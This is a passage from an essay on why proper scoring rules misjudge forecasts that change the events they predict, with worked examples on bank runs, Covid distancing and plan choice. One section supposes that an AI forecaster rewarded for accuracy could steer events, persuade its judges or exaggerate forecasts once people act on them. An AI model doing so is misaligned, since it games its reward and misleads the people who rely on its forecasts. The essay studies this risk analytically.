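| Yes | Yes | 10 | Wrong | Right |
| Yes | No | 100 | Right | Wrong |
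| No | Yes | 10 | – | Right |
| No | No | 100 | – | Wrong |

The effective warner saves everyone 90 and gets a worse label than the warner nobody listened to.

The relative score has the same fault. Suppose the consensus is 10%, and a dissenter correctly says that the chance is 60% if nobody acts. The dissenter's expected score is +0.25 if people ignore the warning, but −0.30 if they act and the chance falls to 5%. A dissenter who sees more than a 45% chance of persuading people therefore expects a negative score for announcing 60%.

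Sometimes no forecast is right, even if the dissenter allows for people's reaction to it. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, imagine policymakers who impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large Covid wave is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the wave, which is otherwise certain. Any forecast above 50% is therefore wrong because it triggers distancing, and any other forecast is wrong because it doesn't. This is known as the prophet's dilemma.

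### Claims that make themselves true

A prediction can also help bring about what it predicts. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call predictions performative if they influence the outcome they are meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

In their numerical example, a biased coin's chance of landing heads depends on the forecast. In one version, the chance is 60% plus a fifth of whatever probability the forecaster announces. Someone who announces 75% is exactly right, with an expected Brier score of 0.188. Someone who announces 83% raises the chance to only 77%, but gets a better expected score of 0.183. The second forecaster overstates the chance of heads but scores better because the higher forecast makes the coin more predictable.

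Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, apply this to a bank run. A newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast p that a bank will suffer a run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. The chance of a run is then:

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The last column of the table assumes that the consensus was 10% before the newspaper published.

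| Published forecast | Chance of a run | Expected Brier score | Expected relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 | −0.01 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 | 0 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 | 0.71 |

Forecasts of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance that the bank will fail are all honest, because each is correct once people have read it. But a forecaster gets the best Brier score by announcing 100%, which very probably ruins the bank. The incentive to do this is far stronger under the relative score, which credits dissenters for the consensus being wrong even when they caused the error. Announcing 100% beats announcing 10% by 0.036 on the Brier score and by 0.71 on the relative score.

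Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under every strictly proper scoring rule, a dishonest forecast can score better than an honest one, even when an honest forecast exists. With the Brier score and a yes-or-no question, the best-scoring forecast can be wrong by at most the forecast's distance from 50% multiplied by the forecaster's influence. Influence is how far the true chance moves for each point the forecast moves. In the coin example, this limit is 33 points × 0.2, or about 7 points.

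For yes-or-no questions, other proper rules can make the error as small as the scorer likes if the forecaster's influence has a known limit. But under those rules, the penalty for the same mistake varies enormously from one probability to another. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small, even with such a limit.

### Influence as a way to earn the reward

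A capable AI system that is rewarded for being proven right can gain by making events match its predictions. If later opinion decides who was right, the system can also gain by persuading the judges or by writing much of what they will read. A good track record wouldn't rule out such influence. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes predictors that shape events while making forecasts that are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes.

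Training doesn't automatically teach a model to exaggerate its forecasts. If a developer repeatedly adjusts the forecasts to match what happened, without accounting for their effect on the outcome, the training doesn't reward exaggeration. In the bank example, a model whose forecast starts below 60% would settle at 10%, and one whose forecast starts above 60% would settle at 90%. Neither forecast is exaggerated, but the starting forecast determines whether the bank is likely to survive.

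*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways the incentive could return. A model might learn to search for whichever forecast would score best. Developers might keep the models with the best records, including some that did well by influencing events. Or a model trained only on past events might behave differently once it knows that people will act on its forecasts. Hudson's evidence is proofs and experiments in a toy environment, so it is unclear how likely any of this is in a large model.

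Developers of forecasting models usually assume that the model can't affect the outcome. Turtel and colleagues describe real-world outcomes as "independent of the model", which was true in their training because the events had already happened. It is also true of tomorrow's temperature in Dallas, even if everyone reads the forecast. But the assumption can fail for elections, share prices and bank runs, or whenever the people who control an outcome consult the model. Turtel and colleagues didn't test what happens when a model's forecasts affect the events it predicts. The assumption is especially doubtful for dissent, which people usually voice to change somebody's mind.

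### Scoring conditional claims

A warner could say, "If nothing is done, there is a 60% chance of a large wave," and the scorer could cancel the claim if somebody acts. Boeken and colleagues prove that adding such a condition makes a correct forecast possible again, provided the forecast affects the outcome only through the action it names. In their Covid example, the correct forecasts are 100% without distancing and 0% with it. Climate scientists already make such forecasts when they predict temperatures under different levels of pollution.

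Cancelling the claim removes the successful warner's expected loss of 0.30 but gives them no credit, so they still do worse than the ignored warner, who expects to gain 0.25.

Forecasters can also lie about the option they want people to avoid. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, a decision maker picks whichever of two plans has the higher forecast chance of success. The true chances are 50% and 25%. An honest forecaster leads them to the first plan and gets an expected Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who says the first plan has only a 20% chance leads them to the second and gets a better expected score, 0.19. Nobody discovers the lie, because nobody tries the first plan. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this in general.

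Decision makers could sometimes choose at random, so that every forecast has some chance of being tested. Hudson objects that people can't credibly commit to choosing terrible options. Decision makers could instead pay forecasters according to how well things turn out, which would reward someone whose warning prevented harm. But they would have to put a number on everything they care about, and they would pay the same for a warning that averted a disaster as for a false alarm that led to an equally burdensome response.

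Hudson proposes having at least two forecasters compete, with each one's score measured against the others' average. A forecaster who makes events more predictable then helps the rivals just as much. The relative score differs because it uses a consensus from before the dissenter spoke. If rivals could respond to the 100% forecast of a bank run, they would say 94.6% and score slightly better than the alarmist. But a dissenter whose good evidence convinces everyone would get no credit either. Hudson's central proof also assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, while a dissenter usually claims to know something the others don't.

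Karger and colleagues use mask mandates to show how conditional forecasts can mislead even when everyone is honest. Suppose mandates cut deaths by a fifth, but governments impose them only in severe waves, which would otherwise kill 100,000 people. Mild waves kill 20,000. An accurate forecaster would predict 80,000 deaths with a mandate and 20,000 without one, which makes mandates look deadly. The scorer needs to know what would happen if only the government's decision changed, and no single event can show that.

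### Estimating what would have happened

Scorers can estimate what would have happened if the warning had been ignored, either with simulations, as Newman and colleagues did, or by asking other forecasters, as in reciprocal scoring. They can then credit a warning that prevented the harm it predicted. But nobody can check these estimates, because the outcome they describe never happened.

The comparison is better planned before anyone acts. If engineers in 1998 had left 200 unimportant chips alone and the failure rate had really been 2.5%, the chance of all 200 continuing to work would have been less than 1%. At the true rate of about 0.001%, all of them would almost certainly have kept working. A trial like this is reasonable for ticket machines but not for nuclear reactors, and it is impossible for the ozone layer because there is no second one to leave alone for comparison.

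In *Y2K aftermath*, Guenier (2000) compares the year 2000 repairs to fire insurance, which isn't a waste of money just because the house didn't burn down. This is a good reason to judge a warning by the evidence available at the time. But insurers can estimate the risk of fire because they know roughly how many houses burn each year, and nobody had records of earlier millennium bugs to estimate the risk from.

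### Scoring forecasts that nobody acts on

A scorer can avoid the problem by keeping forecasts sealed until the event, or by using only questions that resolve too soon for anyone to respond. Boeken and colleagues mention Covid forecasters who looked only a short time ahead, so that new public health measures would make little difference.

However, the most valuable warnings are the ones people should act on. A committee could seal a random tenth of its warnings and score only those, but at the costs in the earlier table, each correct warning it sealed would cost 90. Sealed forecasts also don't show how a forecaster behaves with an audience. A developer who trained a model only on forecasts that nobody read still wouldn't know whether it would exaggerate once people relied on it.
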